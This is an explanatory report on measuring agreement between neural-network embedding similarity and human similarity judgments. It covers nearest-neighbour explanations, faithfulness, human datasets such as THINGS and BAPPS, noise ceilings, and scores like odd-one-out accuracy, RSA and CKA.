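# Measuring agreement between learned embedding similarity and human similarity judgments

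## Embeddings, neighbors and the question of human agreement

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an item, such as a photograph or a word. A computer can calculate the distance between two embeddings, and items whose embeddings are close together count as similar. People judge similarity too, so researchers can show the same photographs to a network and to a group of people and compare the results. Agreement is how closely the network's similarities match people's judgments. Researchers also call it "human alignment" or "representational alignment".

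Agreement matters in practice because many systems support a prediction with a neighbor-based explanation, which shows the training examples nearest to the input. For example, a program that names the bird in a photograph may display five labeled photographs beside the name, and a person may well take their resemblance to the original as the reason for the name.

Classifying by resemblance is much older than neural networks. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace it to the *Book of Optics*, an early 11th-century work in which Alhazen used it to explain how people recognize objects by sight. Fix and Hodges began its mathematical analysis in two technical reports of 1951 and 1952. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, given unlimited training data, the nearest neighbor method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any method could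 reach. Neural networks added learned embeddings as a new kind of space in which to measure resemblance.

### From a photograph to a distance

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a system that identifies bird species from photographs. They used CUB, a standard collection covering 200 species, with 5,994 photographs for training and 5,794 for testing. Their network, a ResNet-50, divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and computes 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the 49 positions gives a single list of 2,048 numbers, called the embedding. None of these numbers is labeled as a feature such as "bill length". They reflect whatever patterns helped the network tell the training photographs apart, and the averaging discards where in the photograph each pattern appeared.

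Two formulas turn a pair of embeddings, *a* and *b*, into a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three dimensions to any number *n*:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of *a*. The result is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus this result.

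Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can pick different nearest neighbors. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, a new photograph might be at (3, 4) and two training photographs at (6, 8) and (4, 3). The photograph at (4, 3) is nearer by Euclidean distance (about 1.4, versus 5), but the one at (6, 8) is nearer by cosine similarity (1, versus 0.96). The two measures rank neighbors identically if the system first scales every embedding to length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b).

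The photographs don't determine which distance measure is right. Nguyen and his co-authors used cosine distance. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) also used it in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, reasoning that it is robust to the changes of scale that a network's internal operations introduce. Other systems use Euclidean distance.

### How the neighbors vote

A k-nearest-neighbor classifier calculates the distance from the new photograph to every training photograph, keeps the *k* closest, and outputs the most common label among them. Nguyen and colleagues set *k* at 20 after trying 10, 20, 50 and 100. If 11 of the 20 photographs nearest to the tern show Caspian Terns, 7 show Elegant Terns and 2 show Common Terns, the system outputs "Caspian Tern" with a confidence of 55%, that label's share of the 20 photographs. On CUB, this procedure labeled 85.46% of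 the test photographs correctly, compared with 85.83% for an ordinary classifier using the same embedding.

Dong and colleagues use the same arithmetic as an explanation. Each of the *k* neighbors gets a weight of 1/*k*, every other training example gets zero, and the weighted labels give the prediction. A viewer who has all 20 photographs and their labels can recount the vote without knowing any machine learning. For this reason, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, counts nearest-neighbor voting among the transparent models. But it adds that the transparency depends on the features, the number of neighbors and the distance function, and that nobody can follow a vote among very many neighbors.

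Viewers often don't see the full vote anyway. Nguyen and colleagues' system displayed at most five neighbors, all from the predicted class. In the tern example, viewers would not see the seven Elegant Terns, and the 55% figure would be the only sign of them.

The features matter far more than the survey's short list might suggest. The 85.46% came from a network trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. With embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, a general collection of images in 1,000 categories, the same vote over the same bird photographs was right only 54.72% of the time. The drop came from a change in the distances, not the voting rule, so recounting the votes would not have explained it.

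### Three similarities

Three kinds of similarity are involved when a viewer looks at the five photographs. The prediction depends on one, the examples are selected using another, and the third is the viewer's own visual judgment.

In a nearest-neighbor classifier, the distances that select the examples also determine the prediction. In many other systems, a classifier makes the prediction and a separate search finds the neighbors. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) credits Caruana and colleagues with suggesting in 1999 that the numbers inside a trained network be used to report which examples lie closest in that space. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, made the prediction depend on neighbors again by comparing an input with its neighbors at each layer of the network. But searching for neighbors after the prediction remains common. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues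 (2023), in *PCNN*, start from a fixed bird classifier and find neighbors by Euclidean distance between embeddings from its last convolutional layer. They then use those neighbors to correct the classifier, but its original label doesn't depend on them.

The difference matters even when the search uses the classifier's own embedding, because the two calculations treat the 2,048 numbers differently. The final layer of an ordinary classifier multiplies each number by a separate weight for each species, adds up the products, and picks the species with the highest total. A number whose weight is about the same for every species has almost no effect on the label. Euclidean distance weights that number the same as all the others, so two photographs can be close together because of features that barely affected the label. The near-tie in accuracy between the vote and the ordinary classifier does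 not show that the difference is unimportant, since two methods can be right equally often on different photographs or for different reasons.

An image's nearest neighbors also depend on which layer is used. Dong and his co-authors took a photograph of a blue car from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and searched for its neighbors at successive layers of one network. Early layers returned pictures with the same blue-and-white coloring but little common structure. Middle layers returned cars with a similar hood and headlights. At the deepest layers, some neighbors looked quite unlike the photograph but shared features of its class, such as wheels. Each set of neighbors would suggest a different reason for the label. The descriptions of what each layer responds to are also interpretations, since Dong and his co-authors inspected the retrieved pictures but did not, for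 instance, recolor the car to see whether its neighbors changed.

A viewer's judgment of similarity may differ from both of the network's measures. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) examined a network that compares patches of an image with learned typical patches, and found that ordinary JPEG compression could drastically lower the similarity score between patches that still looked alike to a person. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues observe that when a bird classifier is wrong, neighbors from the wrongly predicted species often look deceptively like the bird in the photograph, as with a misidentified tern whose five neighbors are all similar-looking Caspian Terns.

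### What the viewer cannot see

Neighbors show which photographs count as similar, but not why. In *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person assumes the color matters but the model is using the shape. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of networks that classify by comparing image parts, reports the same uncertainty about what a similarity score represents. With the tern, the shared feature could be the bill, the pose, or the gray water behind the bird.

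Printing the distance beside each photograph would not help much. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), which describes an interface for classifying heartbeats, notes that the interface's users do not find distances in an embedding space meaningful or familiar. These distances also have no natural scale. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) raises the question of what minimum similarity an explanation should require, and argues that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of another if they cannot understand why the two count as similar.

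Sometimes the neighbors do reveal why a label is wrong. In one example from the 2022 bird study, which also covered ImageNet, the vote labeled a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, as a parachute. The neighbors were parachutes against blue, cloudy skies like the one behind the ibex. A viewer could easily guess the cause of the error because the label was obviously wrong and the pictures had little in common besides the sky.

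Similarity based on irrelevant features is much harder to detect when the paired images share the correct label. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images, with a technique that divides a similarity score among pairs of features in the two images. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the similarity came from text-like annotations on both scans. The network had correctly matched patients with the same diagnosis, but for a reason unrelated to their lungs. A classifier built on this embedding reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, but on the more varied part of the data it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19. The study also found that CLIP, a general-purpose network, relied on a logo in photographs of garbage trucks. When the researchers inserted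 the logo into every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. This drop supports the finding without depending on the technique that first identified the logo.

A viewer comparing two of those X-rays would probably look at the lungs, and it took a separate tool to find the annotations. The reasons behind a similarity score can be recovered, but doing so still requires a separate tool. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* that it is often unclear why two images receive a high or low score. They break embeddings into recurring components, remove one component at a time, and record how much the similarity changes. A simple linear formula could reconstruct the original scores well from those changes, with an R² above 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

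### Faithful and convincing

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the prediction. It is convincing, or "plausible" as the literature usually puts it, if people find it reasonable. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for systems that process language in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to images. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the system reached its result.

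Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right can only measure how convincing it is, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misreports what the model did.

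The two authors want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, and neighbors show why. A complete list of the 20 voters is faithful about the vote but doesn't explain the distances. Five neighbors from the winning class are a partial record of the vote. Five neighbors looked up after an ordinary classifier has decided are not a record of the decision, though they may still be informative about the embedding it used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests to measure faithfulness. These tests make different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

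In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) treat these issues together as the "metric alignment problem". They argue that a good justification needs a neighbor that the model's own embedding selects, which makes it faithful, and that also looks similar to the person. One could easily meet the second requirement by selecting neighbors with another network, trained only to imitate human judgments. The neighbors would then resemble the input more closely while the prediction stayed the same, and the result, they write, "becomes persuasion rather than justification". They propose training a single embedding both to make predictions and to match human similarity judgments, and they tested their ideas on butterfly photographs and chest X-rays.

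Even with a single embedding, agreement measures only whether the person and the network treat the same items as similar, not whether they do so for the same reasons. If both match the tern most closely to the same Caspian Tern, the viewer may have relied on the heavy red bill and the network on the water. If both relied on the bill, the viewer can anticipate which other birds the network will confuse and be wary when the bill is out of view. The photographs on the screen and the measured agreement are the same in both cases. This leaves open whether closer agreement teaches the viewer more about the prediction or only makes it easier to accept.

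## How people's similarity judgments are collected

Researchers can calculate the similarity between items directly from a network's embeddings, but with people they have to set a task and infer similarity from the answers. The choice of task matters because each task detects some differences between items and misses others.

### Ratings and arrangements

In the simplest task, a person sees two items and rates their similarity with a number, usually on a Likert scale with a few steps from "not at all similar" to "very similar". Peterson and colleagues' 2018 ratings are an example. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes them as covering six sets of 120 images. Five sets each cover one domain (animals, fruit, furniture, vegetables or vehicles), and the sixth mixes categories. Each set contains 7,140 pairs, and averaging the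 ratings for every pair gives a complete table of similarities.

Filling the table takes many ratings, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of images. People also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Muttenthaler and his co-authors add that ratings depend on people having conscious access to how similar two images are, which they may not have. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that people find it hard to score pairs consistently and are more reliable when they compare one pair with another.

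In multi-arrangement, a person drags images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how similar they look, and the computer records every distance. One arrangement of 100 images produces 4,950 distances, one for every pair, so a single person can provide a full table. Two datasets made this way are widely reused. Cichy and colleagues had 20 people arrange 118 photographs, and King and colleagues had 20 people arrange two sets of 144, each with three photographs of each of 48 kinds of object. More recently, *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used arrangements by eight people, who each had 45 minutes to place the same 100 images inside a circle.

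A flat screen limits which similarities people can express. At most three points on a flat surface can all be the same distance apart, so a person who finds four images equally different cannot show it. Someone who puts a horse-drawn cart close to both a horse and a car also has to put the horse fairly close to the car. Asking for several arrangements of smaller groups eases the problem, because the relative distance between two images can change from one arrangement to the next. But the method still suits a hundred or so images far better than thousands.

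### Odd-one-out triplets

In an odd-one-out triplet, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. If the items are a cat, a dog and a candelabra, picking the candelabra implies that the cat and dog are more similar to each other than either is to the candelabra. The choice doesn't show whether the cat or the dog is closer to the candelabra, or how similar the cat and dog are. The person must choose even when there is no good answer, as with a knife, a table and a candelabra.

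The largest collection of these judgments uses THINGS, a database of photographs covering 1,854 object categories. The first release, from 2020, had 1.46 million responses from 5,301 workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it to 4.7 million responses from 12,340 workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The instructions were to focus on the object, with no definition of "odd", so each worker could rely on color, shape, use or anything else.

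The 1,854 photographs, one per category, could form 1.06 billion triplets, and the 4.7 million responses cover less than 0.5% of them. Hebart and colleagues therefore drew triplets at random so that every pair of photographs appeared about equally often. Each pair appeared in 7.99 trials on average, usually with a different third photograph each time.

The odd-one-out trials give a similarity for each pair of images. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines it as the probability that people put the two images together, across many different third images. *From photos to sketches*, which used the task to compare photographs with drawings, calculated this probability as the share of the pair's trials in which people picked the third image as the odd one out. If a gull and a duck appear together in eight trials and people pick the third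 image in six of them, their similarity is 0.75.

Eight trials give only a rough estimate for any one pair, so Hebart and colleagues fitted an embedding to all the judgments together. It gives each photograph a value on 66 dimensions, such as how plant-related or how green it is. The embedding predicted 64.13% of the choices they had held out from the fitting. It describes people's choices about these photographs only and cannot process a new one.

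Random sampling also biases the data toward coarse similarity, which separates broad categories. Most random triplets contain three unrelated objects, and no trial contains two photographs of the same kind of object. Knowing that a person separates a tern from a truck reveals little about how they would compare two terns, which is the comparison needed to evaluate a bird classifier's nearest neighbors. The extra data helped somewhat with finer distinctions. Hebart and colleagues used the embeddings from the smaller and larger releases to predict eight existing sets of similarity judgments within broad categories such as animals or vehicles. The embedding from the larger release did better on seven of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.041.

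In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Levels to separate coarse from fine similarity. Some of its triplets contain images from three broadly different categories, some contain three images from the same category, and others test whether people notice a boundary between categories. The researchers also recorded response times as a sign of people's uncertainty.

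Other researchers have used the task for narrower topics. *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports over 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs showing 200 materials. The fitted embedding had 36 dimensions, many of them about surface and texture, such as "repetitive". The features that matter to people thus depend partly on the items they are shown.

For language, ratings remain common. SimLex-999 contains 999 word pairs rated for similarity of meaning. Its raters had to ignore association, so "coffee" and "cup" should score low even though they go together. The STS Benchmark contains sentence pairs scored from 0, for unrelated meanings, to 5, for the same meaning. People can also judge words in triplets. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* describes 1.3 million odd-one-out judgments of 1,388 nouns. A printed noun doesn't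 show an object's color or shape, so comparing these judgments with those for photographs helps separate what people see from what they know.

### Comparisons with a reference

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, a person sees a reference and two candidates, and says which candidate is more like the reference. The viewer of a neighbor-based explanation likewise compares other images with one particular image.

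BAPPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, contains human similarity judgments of small image patches. In each trial, as Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, a person sees a patch and two distorted versions of it, then picks the version closer to the original. They report human consistency of 83% on this task, where guessing would give 50%. NIGHTS, a later dataset, covers the same kind of judgment for whole computer-generated images with higher-level differences. The perceptual metric LPIPS was trained on BAPPS, and DreamSim was trained on NIGHTS.

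A 2AFC answer shows only which of two candidates looks closer to a reference. It doesn't show whether both candidates are nearly identical to the reference or both look nothing like it, or how similar the candidates are to each other. Judgments of five nearest neighbors have a related limitation, because the nearest photographs available may still be poor matches.

BAPPS also includes just-noticeable-difference trials, in which people judge whether they can tell a distorted patch from the original. The results show where a change becomes visible. The task can't measure degrees of difference beyond that point, because people can tell a tern from a gull as reliably as from a truck.

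Roads and Love (2021) extended reference-image comparisons to the ImageNet validation images. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. A person sees nine images in a grid and picks the two most similar to the one in the center. Each trial yields 12 comparisons, because each of the two chosen images is judged closer to the center image than each of the six left over.

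Born and colleagues turned each trial into six odd-one-out triplets by combining the two chosen images with each rejected image and treating the rejected one as odd. This assumes that the two chosen images resemble each other. But if the center image is a horse-drawn cart, a person might reasonably choose a horse and a wagon even if those two don't look alike. Born and colleagues partly allow for this by treating the center image as the context of the choice.

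### The noise ceiling

People often disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their answers. The noise ceiling expresses this limit as a score. For the first THINGS release, the researchers collected 25 responses to each of 1,000 randomly selected triplets and found a ceiling of 67.22%, plus or minus 1.04 points. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

Hebart and colleagues calculate a ceiling on model accuracy by averaging, across triplets, the share of people who made the most common choice. Suppose 60% of people pick the first image as the odd one out, 30% pick the second and 10% pick the third. A model that always picks the first image matches 60% of the responses, the most any fixed answer can match, so this triplet enters the average as 60%.

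An alternative measure is how often two people agree. In the same example, two randomly chosen raters both pick the first image 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), the second 9% and the third 1%, so they agree 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this figure the human consensus. It is never higher than the majority's share, and it is lower whenever the votes split unevenly.

A model scores 60% on this triplet by always giving the majority answer, whereas two people agree only 46% of the time because individual raters sometimes choose a minority answer. The model's higher score therefore doesn't show that it understands similarity better than people do. Models can exceed human agreement for the same reason on Levels, which also scores them against the majority answer. Agreement among people on Levels was 61.92% for coarse triplets, 65.92% for fine ones and 89.21% for those that test a category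 boundary. Some trained models scored above the coarse figure, which Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) attribute to this difference between majority and individual answers.

Hebart and his co-authors point out that their method slightly overestimates the ceiling because it always uses the most common choice in the sample. If people had no preference among three images, the true ceiling would be 33.3%, but the image with the most votes out of 25 would get about 43% of them on average by chance. The bias is much smaller when there is a clear favorite.

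Published ceilings for THINGS differ. Hebart and colleagues give 68.91% for the original data, while Muttenthaler and colleagues give 67.22% in their 2022 paper and 66.67% in their 2024 paper, so a gap of about one percentage point between a model and the ceiling shouldn't be given much importance. Ceilings from different tasks aren't directly comparable either, because the 83% for BAPPS comes from a choice between two options and the THINGS figures come from a choice among three.

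### Objections to a single human similarity

A noise ceiling treats disagreement as scatter around one underlying similarity, which philosophers and psychologists have long doubted exists. Nelson Goodman's essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) is a standard reference for the view that similarity has no single definition, since people can compare the same things in many ways. For example, two birds may be alike in color but not in shape, and the question "how similar are they?" doesn't specify which to count.

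According to Born and colleagues, Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) rejected the theory that similarity corresponds to distance in a space because human judgments are asymmetric and depend on context. The distance from *a* to *b* always equals the distance from *b* to *a*, but a person might readily say that an unfamiliar seabird is like a gull and hesitate to say the reverse. The distance between two points also stays the same when a third point is added, but people may judge the similarity of two items differently when they see other items alongside them.

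Most of the data cannot show whether human similarity judgments are asymmetric, because the tasks rule out asymmetry. An odd-one-out choice leaves a pair together without making either item the reference, and the distance between two images on a screen is the same in both directions. A comparison with a reference could reveal asymmetry if researchers swapped the reference and the candidate, and Born and her co-authors expect Tversky's point about asymmetry to matter most in such tasks. Neighbor-based explanations are one example, since the viewer compares each neighbor with the input.

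Some methods assume symmetry so that they can ask people fewer questions. *Learning Nearest Neighbor Graphs from Noisy Distance Samples* (Mason, Tripathy and Nowak, 2019) treats each human answer as a noisy measurement of a true distance. It assumes that distances are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, which means that a direct path between two items is never longer than a path through a third. If people find shoe A very close to shoe B and very far from shoe C, then B must also be far from C, and nobody has to be asked about that pair. On crowdsourced judgments of shoes, the method was better than competing methods at identifying which shoes people consider most similar. The assumptions can therefore be useful, but the method also reuses an answer about A and B as an answer about B and A, so it would not detect an asymmetry.

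Robert Nosofsky offered a geometric reply in 1986. As Born and colleagues summarize it, distances can match human judgments very well if each dimension of the space has a weight that changes with the context. For two dimensions, the weighted distance is

d(a, b) = √[w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)²]

where a larger weight makes a difference on that dimension count for more. One of Born's triplets shows how this works. It consists of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the cart has something in common with each of the others. Let the first dimension be 1 if the picture contains an animal and the second be 1 if it contains a vehicle. The dog is then at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the cart at (1, 1).

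With both weights at 1, the cart is equally close to the dog and the canoe, so there is no clear odd one out. Raising the weight for animals to 4 leaves the cart at a distance of 1 from the dog but increases its distance from the canoe to 2, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. People also chose the canoe when the context image was a deer. Raising the weight for vehicles would instead make the dog the odd one out. Models that adjust to the context in a related way predict such choices better than models with fixed similarities.

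In his reply, Nosofsky still describes similarity as distance, but each context needs its own set of distances. These distances are symmetric as long as the weights are fixed, and asymmetry can arise only if the weights depend on which item is the reference.

Researchers can make similarity judgments less ambiguous by telling people what to compare. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes an odd-one-out task with 190 objects and three sets of instructions. The first instructions were to choose the two objects most similar in appearance, with the suggestion to consider size, color and shape. The second were to compare concepts, with the suggestion to consider what each object is for. The third were to compare the settings in which the objects occur. A match and a lighter might be paired under the second set but not the first.

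Wang and colleagues collected about a million judgments of 24,342 triplets of computer-generated images. Each question named an aspect to compare, such as lighting, pose or background. Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped it if three or more said they couldn't tell. This produced 257,391 combinations of a triplet and an aspect. AI models proposed the aspects, so the dataset may lack some that people notice but the models didn't propose.

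People still disagreed when the aspect was named. The human consensus on the test questions was 67.5%, which overstates how often different people agreed. Wang and colleagues calculate it by drawing two votes from the recorded shares, so the same vote can be drawn twice and counted as agreeing with itself. With five votes per question, this happens a fifth of the time, and removing those cases would lower the figure to about 59%. The researchers deliberately made the triplets difficult, so the figure doesn't show that naming the aspect is no help.

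### Differences between people

People may disagree because they are careless or undecided, or because they see things in consistently different ways. Repeating a question to the same person helps to separate these causes. When Hebart and colleagues showed workers the same triplets twice, they obtained a ceiling of 86.34%, compared with about 68% when different people answered. A model given each respondent's identity might therefore predict far more of the choices than one that predicts the average person's. The within-person figure is an upper limit, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and workers may have remembered their first answer.

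The eight people in the study by Chong and colleagues arranged the same images, so their judgments can be compared directly. The researchers started from DreamSim, which represents each image by 1,792 numbers, and learned a separate weight for every number for each participant. In effect, they applied Nosofsky's idea to people instead of contexts. They then trained models of each participant's brain activity to match either the general version of DreamSim or that participant's own. The models trained on the personal versions agreed best with the participants' judgments. They also reproduced which participants judged alike, while the models trained on the general version did not. Eight people are too few to show how much individuals vary in the wider population.

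The average also depends on who takes part. Of the THINGS workers, 6,619 gave their gender as female and 4,400 as male. The mean age was 36.7 among those who reported it; 5,170 did not, partly because the earlier trials did not include the question. Workers received $0.10 for 20 trials and typically took just under three seconds per trial, or roughly $5 or $6 an hour. They could do as many trials as they liked, so those who did more have more influence on the average. Hebart and colleagues removed about 15% of the original responses, mostly from workers who answered too fast or too repetitively or gave more than three different ages.

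The object categories in THINGS are meant to represent the nouns of American English, so the choice of objects is biased too. Wang and colleagues warn that their raters don't represent all viewers, and that a metric trained on the raters' answers will have the same bias. The THINGS raters also weren't selected for expertise. An ornithologist who looks first at the bill may compare two terns quite differently from the average crowd worker, and so may a radiologist comparing two X-rays.

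## How agreement between a network and people is scored

To compare a network with people, researchers first have to turn its embeddings into the same kind of answers that people give. Some scores compare these answers one trial at a time. Others compare every pair of items at once, or only each item's nearest neighbors. A network can do well on one score and badly on another, so a claim that it agrees with people is hard to interpret unless researchers name the score they used.

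### Scoring individual choices

For odd-one-out triplets, Muttenthaler and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, calculate the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs. The most similar pair stays together, and the remaining image is the network's odd one out. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network and the person pick the same image:

accuracy = (triplets with matching choices) / (all triplets)

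Suppose an embedding with only two numbers puts a cat at (1, 0.2), a dog at (0.9, 0.4) and a candelabra at (0.1, 1). The cosine is 0.98 for the cat and dog, 0.29 for the cat and candelabra, and 0.50 for the dog and candelabra. The cat and dog have the highest cosine, so the candelabra is the odd one out. If the person also picked the candelabra, the network gets full credit for this triplet.

It would get the same credit if the cat and dog had a cosine of 0.51, just above the next pair. To take the margin into account, researchers convert the three similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. For similarities *s*, the probability that the cat and dog stay together is

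p(cat, dog) = exp(s_cat,dog) / [exp(s_cat,dog) + exp(s_cat,candelabra) + exp(s_dog,candelabra)]

With the cosines above, the formula gives 2.65 / (2.65 + 1.34 + 1.64), or 0.47, so the network's choice has a less than even chance even though it is the obvious one.

The probability is low mostly because cosines only range from −1 to 1. Even if the cat and dog embeddings pointed in exactly the same direction and the candelabra embedding in the opposite one, the probability would be only 0.79. Dividing all three cosines by 0.1 before applying the softmax raises the original probability from 0.47 to 0.99. This keeps the pairs in the same order, so the choices and the accuracy don't change.

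Accuracy is therefore separate from calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people make each choice. For example, among all the pairs that it gives a 0.47 probability of being kept together, people should keep 47% together. The probabilities are usually scored by their likelihood, typically reported as a loss, where lower is better. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. In the noise-ceiling example, people split 60%, 30% and 10% on a triplet. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.90, while a model that assigns 98%, 1% and 1% has an expected loss of 1.85, although both have an accuracy of 60%.

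Muttenthaler and his co-authors use the softmax when they fit a transformation of the embeddings to human choices. They apply it to dot products, which have no upper limit, so the fitting can adjust their scale. Doubling every number in the three example embeddings multiplies the dot products by four and raises the probability for the cat and dog from 0.47 to 0.83. The scale of raw cosines hasn't been fitted to human choices, so their softmax shouldn't be read as the network's confidence.

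Scoring a two-alternative forced choice is simpler. The network's choice is the candidate whose embedding is closer to the reference. If several people judged each trial, the network's credit is the share of them who made the same choice, and the 2AFC score is the average credit over *N* trials:

2AFC score = (1/N) × Σ (share of people who chose the network's candidate)

If four out of five people prefer the first candidate, the network gets 0.8 for choosing it and 0.2 for choosing the other.

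The two tasks test different similarity comparisons within the same embedding. In the example, the candelabra is closer to the dog (0.50) than to the cat (0.29). Only a 2AFC trial with the candelabra as the reference would test whether people agree.

### Comparing whole tables of similarities

If people have rated or arranged every pair in a set of images, researchers can score agreement across all the pairs at once with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They calculate the network's similarity for every pair, list the human similarities in the same order, and correlate the two lists. They leave out each image's comparison with itself and count each pair once, so *n* images give *m* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The 144 images in one of King's sets give 10,296 pairs.

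Muttenthaler and colleagues use Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks. If *D* is the difference between a pair's rank in the network's list and its rank in the human list, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / [m(m² − 1)]

A score of 1 means the two lists have the same order, and 0 means their ranks are uncorrelated. Suppose people rate the similarity of the cat and dog at 0.9, the cat and candelabra at 0.2, and the dog and candelabra at 0.1. The network also ranks the cat and dog as most similar but reverses the order of the other two pairs, so ΣD² is 2 and ρ is 0.5. Its odd-one-out accuracy on the same three items is 100%.

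Spearman correlation uses ranks, so people and the network don't have to use the same scale. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) keeps more of the numerical information. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA for comparing networks with each other. CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which earlier measures had failed to do. Researchers can compare a network with people by replacing one network's similarity table with a table of human similarities.

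The calculation starts with two *n* by *n* tables, *K* and *L*. In the standard version, each entry is the dot product of two embeddings. Centering subtracts the average of each entry's row and column and adds back the average of the whole table. If *K′* and *L′* are the centered tables, then

CKA(K, L) = Σ K′ᵢⱼL′ᵢⱼ / √[Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²]

where each sum covers every cell. The formula is the cosine similarity from the beginning of the report, applied to whole tables instead of single embeddings. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between them. The numerator, divided by (*n* − 1)², is called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, and many papers write the CKA formula in terms of it. For two tables of dot products the result lies between 0 and 1. Raw human ratings don't always form a table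 that could have come from dot products, and then the score can fall outside that range.

Rotating an embedding or multiplying all of it by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching a single dimension does. Kornblith and his co-authors chose these properties because rotation preserves the distances between items and stretching one dimension does not. They also tested a version that replaces the dot product with exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the Euclidean distance between two items. A small σ makes this value almost zero for distant pairs, so close pairs dominate the score. The two versions gave similar results in most of their experiments.

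### Comparing lists of neighbors

A neighbor-based explanation uses only a small part of the similarity table, namely the few items closest to the input. Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbor overlap scores this part directly. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give the formula, which follows Huh and colleagues' work from 2024. For each item *i*, let *X*(*i*) be its *k* nearest neighbors in one space and *Y*(*i*) its *k* nearest neighbors in the other. Then

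overlap = (1/n) × Σ |X(i) ∩ Y(i)| / k

where the vertical bars count the items on both lists. If the network's five nearest neighbors for a tern include three of the five that people find most similar, the tern contributes 0.6.

The score ignores distances and the order within each list, so a network can match people perfectly on five neighbors even if people think all five are poor matches. It also depends on *k*. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) uses *k* = 5, on the grounds that a larger value would turn the score into a measure of global structure. If *k* is *n* − 1, every other item is on both lists, so the overlap is always 1. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) describes a related score, CKNNA, which applies the CKA calculation only to mutual nearest neighbors instead of all pairs of samples.

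Neighbor overlap is hard to use with people mainly because it requires human similarities for every pair, precise enough to identify the closest few. Arrangement datasets are small, and THINGS has about eight trials per pair, so many candidates for an image's nearest neighbor are tied or differ by a single answer. Researchers can instead use the embedding fitted to all the judgments, but then the human neighbors partly depend on the fitted model.

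### How a high score can miss the neighbors

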